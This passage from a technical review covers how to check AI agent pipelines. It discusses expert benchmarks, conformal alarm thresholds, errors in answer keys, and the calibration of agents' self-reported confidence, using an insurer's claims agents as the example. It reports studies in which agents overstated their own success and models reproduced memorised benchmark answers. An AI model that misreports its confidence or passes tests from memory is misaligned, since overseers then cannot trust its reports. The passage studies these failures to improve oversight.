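In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) graded medical calculations, such as risk scores, in four steps: the formula, the patient's values, the arithmetic and the final answer. An answer counted as right only if every step was right. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%, so many of its acceptable answers had apparently come from faulty work. But the researchers also replaced the original 5% tolerance with a much stricter one, which probably accounts for part of the fall. Their method also records which step failed first, which is the information needed to fix the error.

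Finance has fewer expert benchmarks for intermediate conclusions. *FinEvo-Bench* (2026) uses Claude Code to score professional financial work against a rubric, but it scores only the finished deliverable, not the stages that led to it.

All of these studies used test cases. None ran a controlled experiment in a live pipeline, with expert comparison for some cases and not others, and none tested known-answer cases or expert ranges. Support for using those designs on live work therefore comes mostly from reasoning and from results in related fields.

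### How far from the experts is too far?

Someone has to decide how far a claim can diverge from an expert range before it is stopped. Conformal prediction can set this threshold from data. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) summarises the usual version, which sets the threshold using cases held back for this purpose.

1. Choose a score that rises as an output moves away from the benchmark.
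2. Collect $n$ past cases in which experts confirmed that the agent's output was right. These must not be the cases that the experts used to set the ranges.
3. Compute the score for each case and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Choose the share $\alpha$ of right outputs that the check may flag by mistake. The threshold is the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
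5. Flag any new output whose score is above the threshold.

With 99 expert-checked cases and a 5% allowance, the threshold is the 95th smallest score ($100 \times 0.95 = 95$). If a new correct output comes from the same kind of work as the 99 cases, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It exceeds the threshold only if it is one of the five highest, which has a 5% chance. This holds whatever the distribution of the scores or the quality of the benchmark. With fewer than 19 cases, a 5% allowance gives no usable threshold.

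Suppose an insurer's assessment agent estimates repair costs, and the insurer's adjusters (the employees who assess damage) expect a rear bumper to cost between €1,200 and €2,000. An estimate's score is its distance from the middle of the range, divided by half the range's width. For an estimate of $x$ euros, this is $|x-1600|/400$. An estimate at the edge of its range scores 1, whether it is for a bumper or an engine. If the 95th smallest score among 99 correct past estimates is 1.6, the check flags scores above 1.6, which for the bumper means estimates below €960 or above €2,240.

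| What happened | Agent's estimate | Correct amount | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary repair | €1,750 | €1,750 | 0.4 | Passes, rightly |
| The bumper contains a camera and sensors | €2,900 | €2,900 | 3.3 | Flagged, although right |
| The agent included a €600 headlight that the insurer had already paid for | €1,700 | €1,100 | 0.3 | Passes, although wrong |
| The agent misplaced a decimal point | €17,500 | €1,750 | 39.8 | Flagged, rightly |

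A separate range for bumpers with cameras would prevent the false alarm, but no range for bumpers would catch the headlight error, because the wrong total is closer to the middle of the range than the correct total. The insurer has to compare the list of parts with its earlier payments to catch that error.

### What the 5% leaves out

The allowance limits false alarms on comparable correct outputs but doesn't guarantee what share of errors the check will catch. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims contain a wrong estimate. The check will flag about 48 of the 950 correct claims. The guarantee holds whether the check also flags 40 of the wrong claims, so that nearly half of its flags point to real errors, or only five, so that about nine in ten flags are false alarms.

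*PrefixGuard* (2026), a system that warns of failures while an agent is still running, shows how wide this gap can be. The limit was set at false alarms in 10% of successful runs. On τ²-Bench, one version caught 84% of failures with false alarms in 9% of successes. On two other benchmarks, no version caught more than about a third of failures. Of the 48 versions, 25 never raised an alert in testing, because their scores had only a few levels and too many successful runs had reached the highest one. An insurer could have the same problem with a model that rates estimates from one to five. If 10% of correct estimates get the worst rating, and the insurer allows false alarms on only 5% of correct estimates, it can't flag any estimates without exceeding that limit.

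To limit missed errors, the insurer needs a second set of cases whose outputs are known to be wrong. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) takes this approach to detect answers invented by language models, setting the threshold using only such answers. With 99 wrong estimates, flagging everything at or above the 20th smallest score would catch at least 80% of comparable errors on average. But that threshold may be lower than the one that limits false alarms, in which case no single threshold meets both targets. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), which deals with robots, tests candidate thresholds against both targets and sets no alarm if none passes. For the insurer, that result would suggest that the score can't separate right estimates from wrong ones well enough.

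The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 99 cases that the insurer might have drawn. For any particular set, the false-alarm rate will usually be between 2% and 9%. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes a stricter method, by Tong and colleagues, that keeps the rate below a chosen level with high probability. For 99 cases, this means using the 98th smallest score as the threshold instead of the 95th, which gives at least 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 5%. The higher threshold will miss more errors.

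*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* and *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) both point out that a guarantee for each stage does not extend to the whole run. If ten stages each have a 5% allowance for false alarms, and those alarms are independent, about 40% of correct runs will trigger at least one false alarm. Dividing the allowance by ten would bring this down to 5%, but each stage would then need at least 199 checked cases. The robotics study's method needs fewer, because it takes the highest score in each successful run and sets the threshold from those scores. The insurer could do this with 99 correct runs, provided that a score of 2 is about equally unusual at every stage.

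This depends on the new claims being similar to the old ones. If repair prices rise, more correct estimates will exceed the threshold. If the insurer replaces the model behind its assessment agent, it has to collect new scores, because the old ones describe a different agent.

### Do the experts agree?

Experts often disagree, so a conclusion that differs from one expert's is only limited evidence of an error. For *ReviewPilot* (2026), a system for systematic reviews, two annotators independently screened 87 biomedical records and 90 on human-computer interaction. On the biomedical records, the system's model, gpt-6-luna, agreed with each annotator more than they agreed with each other. On the human-computer interaction records, its agreement was higher than theirs with one annotator and lower with the other. In the study of medical calculations, experts gave the same verdict on 85% to 96%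 of the answers, depending on the step.

Clear definitions help experts agree, as they did for the experts behind the MAST failure labels. Where differences remain, a range reflects them better than a single figure, and it should be at least as wide as the spread of the experts' estimates. Microsoft's team proposed having several experts review each reference answer to reduce individual bias.

The result can also change with the question that experts answer. In the epidemiology study, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.91 against published reviews for recognising articles that contained mathematical models of disease transmission. Six epidemiologists then looked at a sample of its output and judged that only 40% of the transmission models it had flagged were relevant. The two figures don't conflict, because they are different measures on different samples, but someone who had seen only the first would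 have trusted this stage too much.

### Errors in the answer key

Even where experts agree, the recorded answer can be wrong. Three experts independently reviewed each problem before it entered SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repairs mentioned earlier. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the set's 500 problems, the ones that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

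In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One problem's tests required a specific function name that the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and covered things nobody had asked for. One problem's tests checked the fixes for three issues when its description covered only one.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI selected, which a model had often failed. If all the others were sound, about 16% of the whole benchmark would be flawed. But a pipeline also mainly checks cases where its output differs from the benchmark, which is where a wrong answer key does the most damage.

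As agents improve, errors in the benchmark account for a larger share of the disagreements between agent and benchmark. Suppose an agent and the benchmark are each wrong on 5% of cases, independently of each other. About half of their disagreements then come from benchmark errors. If the agent's error rate falls to 1% and the benchmark's stays at 5%, that share rises to about 84%.

Errors were also common in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In June 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, it corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Routine insurance claims are much easier to judge than research mathematics, so the insurer's error rate should be lower. Still, expert review had not been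 enough to find the errors in either benchmark.

Sometimes the answer key is wrong because models helped write it. MedCalc-Bench, the source of the medical calculations above, used GPT-4 to extract the patients' values. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, estimate that at least 27% of its test answers are probably wrong or impossible to compute. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, separately found more than 20 errors in the calculators that produced the answers.

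Such errors also affect models trained on the answers. In an experiment by Ye and colleagues, a model trained on recomputed answers did 13.5 percentage points better on cases labelled by physicians than one trained on the originals. These models were trained to solve the problems, not to rate solutions, but a scoring model trained on bad ratings would presumably do worse too.

Wrong labels can also weaken a conformal threshold. Suppose five of the insurer's 99 "correct" estimates were wrong and had the five highest scores. The 95th smallest score would then come from one of these errors, and the check would pass any new error whose score was no higher.

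Benchmarks can also become outdated. Microsoft's team stopped requiring exact matches after web links in its expert answers went out of date. Models can also learn a benchmark's answers. In OpenAI's audit, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of some SWE-bench Verified problems or their solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning drew on knowledge of the software's later release notes. An agent that gives the expert answer may therefore have remembered it, so a match is weak evidence of how the agent will handle a new case. An insurer can reduce this risk by keeping its test claims private and replacing them regularly.

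OpenAI initially recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were also broken.

### Flags as a reason to look again

These errors are a strong argument against letting a benchmark overrule an agent automatically, but a weaker one against using benchmarks at all, because a disagreement can instead prompt someone to review the case. The reviewer may find that the agent was wrong, that the benchmark was wrong, or that the case was unusual.

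In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid, but it completed a human review before releasing corrected scores.

Ye and colleagues had five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro recompute each answer in MedCalc-Bench and accepted a new answer if at least four agreed. Physicians then worked out 50 of the cases where the old and new answers differed most, usually without seeing either answer. The original answers matched the physicians' in 20% of these cases and the new ones in 74%. These percentages are a poor guide to the benchmark as a whole, because the researchers chose the cases for their large disagreements. But about a quarter of the new answers in the sample were also wrong by the physicians' standard, so the new answers should not have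 replaced the old ones automatically.

Reviewing discrepancies can also show that the agents found something the experts had missed. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* tested a workflow that used GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini-high for extraction, according to otto-SR's *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*. Across 12 medical reviews, the workflow found 114 eligible studies, compared with the original authors' 64. Two people reviewed every discrepancy. A comparison that treated the original lists as correct would have counted the extra studies as the workflow's mistakes.

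An adjuster who reads the agent's estimate before reviewing a flagged case may accept it, so it is better to ask for an independent judgement first. When reviewing SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI's engineers formed their own view before they used the automated analysis. *GUIDE* (2026), a system for writing clinical guidelines, saves experts time by showing a short summary when its screening agents agree and each agent's detailed reasoning when they differ. But agents with the same blind spot may agree on a wrong answer, and the expert will then see only the summary.

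Reviewers who look only at flagged cases will also never see the headlight that the insurer paid for twice. They should therefore spend some of their time on a random sample of claims that passed, which is the only way to estimate how many errors the check misses. The sample is also useful for updating the threshold. If the insurer added only flagged estimates that turned out to be right, its set of correct cases would fill up with high scores. The threshold would then rise with each update, and the check would catch fewer errors.

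## How reliable is the confidence that an agent reports?

Expert benchmarks cover only the kinds of cases experts have judged, but an agent can attach a probability of being right to any output. If the insurer's extraction agent reported being only 60% sure of the accident date, the pipeline could send the claim to a person before the payment agent transferred any money. This works only if the agent reports lower probabilities when it is wrong than when it is right. In experiments published in 2026, agents often failed to do this, and most of the remedies improved the probabilities themselves more than how well they ranked right answers above wrong ones.

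### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is calibrated if outputs with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time, and likewise for every other value. The usual measure of how far a score departs from this is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $n$ outputs into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the share of right outputs and the average confidence, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

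$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|.$$

Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct outputs above incorrect ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Below 0.5, incorrect outputs tend to score higher than correct ones.

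A score can have one property without the other. The table shows two agents that each produce 100 outputs, 70 of them right.

| Reported confidence | ECE | AUROC | What passes a gate at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for every output | 0 | 0.5 | Nothing |
| 0.95 for right outputs, 0.90 for wrong ones | 0.305 | 1 | Everything, including all 30 errors |

The second agent's ECE is $0.7 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.90$, or about 0.31. Its scores are poor as probabilities, yet a gate at 0.92 would stop every error and nothing else. No gate on the first agent's scores would be useful. The ECE also depends on how the scores are binned. If 0.90 and 0.95 fall into the same bin, the second agent's ECE drops to 0.235, although its outputs and scores have not changed.

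*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting calibration and ranking together. If a study reports only a low expected calibration error (ECE), its confidence score may be the same for every output and so unable to rank them.

### Where does the number come from?

There are four main sources of a confidence score, and they differ in what they require.

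| Source | How it works | What it needs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | The agent writes a probability next to its output | Only a prompt | The agent may write 0.95 whether or not it is right |
| Token probabilities | A program averages the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote | Access that many commercial models don't offer | "Paris" and "It's Paris" share the probability between them, although they mean the same |
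| Repeated samples | The agent does the task several times, and a program measures how often the answers agree | Several times the compute | The samples may share a misreading |
| Features of the whole run | A small model combines signals such as the number of steps and changes in token probabilities | Finished runs with known outcomes | The same signals may mean something else on other tasks |

If the extraction agent misreads 03/07 in eight samples out of ten, as in the voting example, the wrong date gets an agreement score of 0.8. Its token probabilities could be similarly high.

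Early results on confidence stated as a number were encouraging. Lin and colleagues recount that in 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found large models to be roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, given suitable prompts. The same study found that training on human feedback could make the models more overconfident. Those results concern single answers by models that are now very old, so they provide little evidence of how well an agent can judge a long piece of work.

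### Will this repair work?

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 software repairs from SWE-bench Pro. Another agent, built on the same model, then estimated the chance that each repair was correct. It could read the code but not run any tests. The researchers also collected estimates made before any work had started, and estimates from an agent told to look for bugs first.

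| Model | Repairs that worked | Mean estimate after the work | AUROC, before the work | AUROC, after the work | AUROC, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models were badly overconfident and ranked the repairs little better than chance. Across all the methods, 62% of the confidence estimates for failed repairs were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of those for successful repairs were below 0.3.

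The estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than those made after it, although they used less information. The differences could easily be due to chance, but the pattern held for all three models. Seeing a plausible repair may reassure an agent more than it should. In one task, the first estimate was a 45% chance of success, because the repair depended on the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a sensible-looking patch, the reviewing agent estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

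Asking the agent to look for bugs lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, but more than doubled the cost. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points for repairs that worked and 12 points for repairs that failed, so they became more pessimistic but no better at distinguishing the two. Estimates from Gemini and Claude fell more for failed repairs than for successful ones, as desired, but 100 tasks were too few to confirm this difference.

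OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, which probably makes the agents look more overconfident than they are. If the sample contained 30 broken tasks and every repair failed on them, the success rates on the other 70 would be 50%, 31% and 39%. The mean estimates would still be more than 20 points too high. Wrong labels also lower the AUROC, so the estimates may rank the repairs somewhat better than the table suggests.

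As with the correlated errors discussed earlier, comparing the three models' estimates would not have exposed the problem. Before starting the tasks, all three made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of them, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

### When stated confidence does help to rank

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, found the same overconfidence but much better ranking. The study tested five models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, GLM-4.7, Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B) on five benchmarks, with 100 tasks for each combination of model, prompt and benchmark. The agents shopped in a simulated store (WebShop), did chores in a simulated household (ALFWorld) or used copies of real websites (REAL). The other two benchmarks were versions of WebShop and ALFWorld in which half of the requests were incomplete.

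Stated confidence was higher than actual success in every combination. GPT-5.1's ECE ranged from 0.24 to 0.66. But the confidence stated at the last step had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.93 on WebShop and 0.54 to 0.95 on ALFWorld, depending on the model and prompt. The results on REAL were erratic, partly because some models succeeded so rarely that one or two tasks determined the AUROC.

The kind of task may explain why these agents ranked their work better than those in the software study. An agent that has run out of steps without putting the mug on the desk has good reason to report low confidence, but an agent that has written a patch gets no such signal, because hidden tests decide whether the patch works. The insurer's extraction agent is probably more like the patch-writing agent, since a record with the wrong date looks as complete as one with the right date.

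High AUROC values can also come from the length of the run rather than the confidence. One of Matsnev's scores multiplies the confidence values of all steps, and it reached an AUROC of 0.91 on ALFWorld with GPT-5.1 under the simplest prompt. When Matsnev replaced every confidence value with a random number between zero and one, the AUROC was 0.92. A score of one divided by the number of steps reached 0.96. Failed runs in ALFWorld tend to be longer, and each extra step multiplies the score by a number below one, so random numbers can predict failure too. Matsnev's formula takes a root of the product, which would largely remove this effect, but the published scores are consistent only with the plain product.

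Multiplying the steps' confidence scores also underestimates success when steps tend to fail together, as in the ten-stage pipeline. But when Lin and colleagues tested chains of four questions, overconfidence at single steps was a larger source of error. Expected calibration error rose from 0.16 to 0.20 for single steps to 0.36 to 0.53 for the whole chain.

A single confidence number also combines different kinds of doubt. The extraction agent may be unsure because the scan is blurred or because "03/07" is ambiguous, and asking the customer what she meant helps only in the second case. Matsnev had agents report two numbers, one for the chosen action and one for how incomplete the request was. An agent had to ask for clarification if the second number reached 0.5.

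Reporting two numbers worked better than reporting one, but the results were still modest. Averaged over the five models, agents that reported two numbers were right about whether to ask 68% of the time on ALFWorld and 49% on WebShop. Always asking would have been right 50% of the time, because half of the requests were incomplete. With GPT-5.1, success on the ordinary REAL tasks also fell from 32% to 19%. Matsnev suggests that the extra assessment takes up reasoning that the agent would otherwise use for the task.

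### Does confidence fall when a run goes wrong?

A pipeline could save work by stopping a run that is likely to fail. Lin and colleagues asked four agents at every step how likely the run was to succeed. Two answered 300 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several documents, with at most six steps per question. The other two did household tasks in ALFWorld, with at most 50 steps per task. The table shows the average stated probability minus the success rate, so positive numbers mean overconfidence.

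| Model and task | Runs that succeeded | Gap at early steps | Gap at late steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | −0.096 | +0.286 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 72% | +0.245 | +0.608 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 32% | +0.301 | +0.832 |

All four agents were overconfident late in a run, though the late figure for Gemini comes from only 13 answers. This is probably mainly because most runs that are still going at a late step are going badly. In the first row, 77% of the runs that ended after three steps succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached a sixth step. The agents did not lower their estimates enough to match this drop.

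In the software study by Kaddour and colleagues, confidence fell as the work went on. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its success rate. But the estimates fell almost equally for repairs that worked and repairs that failed. The two studies are compatible because the software study measured every run at the same fractions of its length, so long runs did not dominate the late estimates. In both studies, the change in confidence was a poor guide to which runs were failing.

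Lin and colleagues also compared stated confidence with a forecast that used only the number of steps so far. With Gemini on HotpotQA, stated confidence ranked the runs better but was much worse calibrated. On ALFWorld, the step-count forecast did better on both measures for both models. Llama's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.293 there, so relying on it would have been worse than ignoring it. For the insurer, a limit on the number of steps is a simple alternative that any confidence score should outperform.

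Confidence in single actions gave little warning either. In ALFWorld, the researchers could identify an agent's first mistake by checking whether a step moved it further from the goal. At that step, Qwen's average confidence in its action was 0.86 and Llama's was 0.84, so a gate that blocked actions with confidence below 0.8 would probably have let most of these mistakes through. After such a mistake, only 10% of Qwen's runs and 8% of Llama's succeeded.

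### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration replaces each score with the past success rate of outputs with similar scores. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to do this, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. Both need past outputs that someone has checked.

Isotonic regression would perfect the scores of the agent that reported 0.95 when right and 0.90 when wrong, by turning 0.95 into 1 and 0.90 into 0. It would change nothing for the agent that always reported 0.7. Recalibration that never reverses the order of two scores can't improve the ranking except by creating ties.

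Platt scaling lowered the ECE of GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates in the software study from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for looking for bugs. The AUROC would still have been about 0.58, so the recalibrated estimates must mostly lie near the overall success rate of 35%. They would be of little use for deciding which repairs to accept, because a gate at 80% would pass hardly any.

The extreme case is Llama on ALFWorld, where recalibration brought the ECE to zero by giving almost every answer the same probability of about 11%, the average success rate over all steps.

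A low average calibration error can also hide poor calibration at some steps. For Qwen2.5-32B on HotpotQA, recalibrating all steps together lowered the ECE from 0.125 to 0.028, but overconfidence at late steps hardly changed. There were few late steps, so they had little effect on the fitted curve or the overall ECE. A pipeline should therefore check calibration separately for each stage and, in long runs, for early and late steps.

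To improve the ranking, one has to add information. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, do this with a method called Holistic Trajectory Calibration. A program computes 48 features from the token probabilities of a finished run. They describe how confidence changed between steps, how stable it was within a step, how the first and last steps looked, and how long the run was. A logistic regression, a simple model that gives each feature a weight, turns them into a probability of success:

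$$C = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b)}}.$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ holds the features, and the method learns the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ from past runs. A smaller version drops the features that contribute least. The researchers tested the method with six models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which are now old. The table compares the smaller version with stated confidence on simple factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science (GPQA) and very hard expert questions (HLE).

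| Benchmark | ECE, stated | ECE, whole run | AUROC, stated | AUROC, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| HLE | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

The ranking improved by about ten points on the first two benchmarks, which recalibration alone could not have done. On HLE, almost all of the gain was in calibration. The exact ECE values are somewhat uncertain because Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers, and it agreed with human experts only 90% to 95% of the time. That implies an error rate of 5% to 10%, which is larger than an ECE of 0.031.

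### Training an agent on how its runs ended

Another approach is to train the agent itself to state better numbers. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024 with seven billion parameters. At every step the agent stated a confidence $c$ that the run would succeed. Training rewarded it according to the outcome $Y$, which was 1 for success and 0 for failure:

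$$r = 1-(c-Y)^2.$$

This rule rewards honesty. If the true chance of success is $p$, the average reward is

$$1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2,$$

which is highest when $c = p$. An agent that reports 0.9 for a run with a 50% chance of success therefore earns less on average than one that reports 0.5.

In a first experiment, the agent learned from recorded runs. Its AUROC on other recorded runs rose from 0.52 to 0.68 on ALFWorld, from 0.58 to 0.72 on TextWorld (a set of text adventure games) and from 0.46 to 0.85 on WebShop. A forecast that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output reached 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, beating the trained agent on ALFWorld and TextWorld. After Hathidara removed what these two cues could explain, the trained confidence still had an AUROC of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, compared with roughly chance before training. The agent had therefore learned something beyond the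 two cues, but on ALFWorld and TextWorld it had learned less than the unadjusted AUROCs suggest.

In a second experiment, the agent trained on its own live runs in ALFWorld, with four variants of the reward. The ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this drop came from the agent lowering its average confidence from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16. Lower confidence matched the outcomes better because failed runs are longer, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful runs. The AUROC on the first three steps, which rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, is better evidence of improvement. The agent's success rate stayed at about 20%, so the training did not harm its performance.

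### Why hard tasks are easier to recognise than failing attempts

A run can fail because the task is hard for the agent, or because the agent makes a mistake on a task it can usually do. To measure these separately, Hathidara first checked whether average confidence was higher on tasks with higher success rates. Hathidara also compared confidence in successful and failed attempts at the same task, so that difficulty could not explain any difference.

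The gain in ALFWorld was mostly in recognising hard tasks. At the first step, before the agent had received any feedback, training raised AUROC from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. Within the same task, AUROC for the first three steps was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after. These within-task figures come from only 15 to 20 tasks with mixed results, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed.

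Hathidara attributes this to how the training works. The agent attempts each task six times, and the training reinforces whatever earned more reward than the average of those six attempts. If all six fail, the steps with the lowest confidence earn the most reward, whatever the agent did in them. The agent therefore learns to report low confidence on that kind of task from the first step. If the agent succeeds at a task 10% of the time, all six attempts fail in 53% of groups ($0.9^6$), so this happens often.

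To learn to recognise a failing attempt, the agent needs groups in which some attempts succeeded and others failed. Even then, every attempt has the same task description, and a successful attempt may differ from a failed one in only a single action. In TextWorld, the same training still improved within-task AUROC by 0.07 over the first three steps, but that gain disappeared when Hathidara looked at whole runs.

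An insurer's agent trained this way might learn to report low confidence on every claim with an ambiguous date. That would help the insurer decide which claims a person should read. But if the agent read the same claim twice and produced two different dates, the confidence scores would be little help in choosing between them.

### What a threshold can do

Suppose the extraction agent gets 50 of 1,000 claims wrong, and the insurer has a person review the 100 claims with the lowest confidence. The table shows roughly how many errors this review would catch, assuming the scores of right and wrong outputs follow bell curves of equal width.

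| AUROC | Errors caught | Error rate among the other 900 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10% | 5.0% |
| 0.58 | 16% | 4.7% |
| 0.64 | 21% | 4.4% |
| 0.75 | 34% | 3.6% |
| 0.85 | 52% | 2.7% |
| 0.95 | 79% | 1.2% |

The best AUROC in the software study was 0.64. A confidence score with that AUROC would catch about a fifth of the errors. If all ten stages of a pipeline had such a score and people repaired every error it caught, the share of correct runs would rise from 60% to 67%. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would rise to 78%. In both cases, about 65% of runs would need at least one human review if the flags at different stages were independent. Comparing the record with the customer's papers would probably achieve more for less work, but this check can be combined with confidence scores.

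After recalibration on the pipeline's own data, the threshold corresponds to a probability that a record is correct. The insurer can then decide, for example, to pay automatically only where that probability is at least 98%, and can weigh the cost of a wrong payment against the cost of a review. (The conformal thresholds described earlier limit how often the check stops correct work.) The insurer still has to confirm the figure on new cases. If people check 300 randomly chosen outputs above the threshold and find no errors, the true error rate is below 1% with about 95% confidence.

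### When the tasks or the model change

A threshold can start to pass outputs that are more likely to be wrong, even if right outputs still rank above wrong ones as often as before. Suppose the insurer recalibrated the scores when 95% of records were right, and a new type of claim form lowers this to 80%. The overall odds of a record being right fall from 19 to 1 to 4 to 1. The odds for an output with a score of 0.98 fall in the same proportion, from 49 to 1 to about 10 to 1. An output that just passes a gate at 0.98 now has about a 9% chance of being wrong, up from 2%.

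Something similar may have happened when Zhang and colleagues moved their method between benchmarks. A version trained on multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro) and applied to HLE had an ECE of 0.504, compared with 0.031 for a version trained on HLE. Both had an AUROC of about 0.64. They attribute the poorer calibration to different patterns of reasoning, but a lower success rate on the harder questions would have the same effect. In that case, a modest number of checked outputs from the new task might be enough to correct the scores.

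However, the ranking can get worse when the method is used on a different benchmark from the one it was trained on. When the researchers tested a version trained on SimpleQA on GPQA, the AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.71 for a version trained on GPQA, and the ECE tripled to 0.304. Transfer between similar tasks worked better. The version trained on SimpleQA did as well on HotpotQA as one trained on HotpotQA. Training on seven benchmarks together also improved calibration on an eighth, GAIA, which tests general assistants. The ECE was 0.118, compared with 0.142 for training on GAIA itself, though the ranking was slightly worse (AUROC 0.65 against 0.69).

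Changing the model can change the scores as much as changing the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more of the same HotpotQA questions correctly than Qwen2.5-32B, but its ECE was twice as high. It was also overconfident at the early steps, where Qwen had been underconfident, so a recalibration curve fitted to Qwen would have raised early confidence estimates that needed to be lowered for Gemini.

After such a change, the insurer should stop treating the scores as probabilities until people have checked a fresh sample. In the meantime, it can keep sending the 10% of claims with the lowest scores to a person, since this depends only on how the scores rank the claims. But that share stays at 10% even if the new model makes more mistakes, so people still need to check a random sample of the claims that pass.

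## Does it help to pass confidence from agent to agent?

So far, a person has acted on an agent's confidence score, or the score has been compared with a fixed threshold. A pipeline can also send the score along with the result, so that the next agent can decide how much to rely on that result. If the extraction agent reports 60% confidence in the accident date, the assessment agent can open the garage's invoice before it decides on the claim.

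A biased score is more dangerous when an agent reads it than when an employee does. An employee who reads the scores every day may learn that an agent's 90% means about 70%, but an agent that starts each claim afresh can't learn this. Suppose the assessment agent opens the invoice only if confidence in the date is below 0.8, and the extraction agent's scores are 0.2 too high. A date with a 65% chance of being right then arrives with a score of 0.85, so the assessment agent doesn't open the invoice. Scores that are too low cause needless checks and may lead the next agent to replace a correct value.

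### Why can't a pipeline just multiply the scores?

Suppose three stages each report 0.9, and each is in fact right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right in $0.9^3$, or 72.9%, of runs. If no two errors ever fall in the same run, the figure is 70%, and if they always fall in the same runs, it is 90%. For stages with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the limits are

$$\max\Bigl(0,\; 1-\sum_i (1-p_i)\Bigr) \;\le\; P(\text{all right}) \;\le\; \min_i p_i.$$

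To find out where in this range a pipeline lies, people have to check every stage of a sample of finished runs, because the scores alone can't show it.

The answer also depends on what each agent means by 0.9. The assessment agent may mean that its decision has a 90% chance of being right if the record is right. If every agent reports confidence in this sense, the product is exact even when errors are correlated. Writing $R_i$ for "stage $i$ is right",

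$$P(R_1, R_2, R_3) = P(R_1)\,P(R_2 \mid R_1)\,P(R_3 \mid R_1, R_2).$$

But the agent may mean that the decision has a 90% chance of being right after allowing for a wrong record. In that case, the last agent's score is the confidence in the final answer, and multiplying it by the earlier scores would count the earlier risks twice. The product also leaves out runs in which a later stage repairs an earlier mistake. The question "How confident are you?" could have either meaning, so the handoff form should specify which one is intended.

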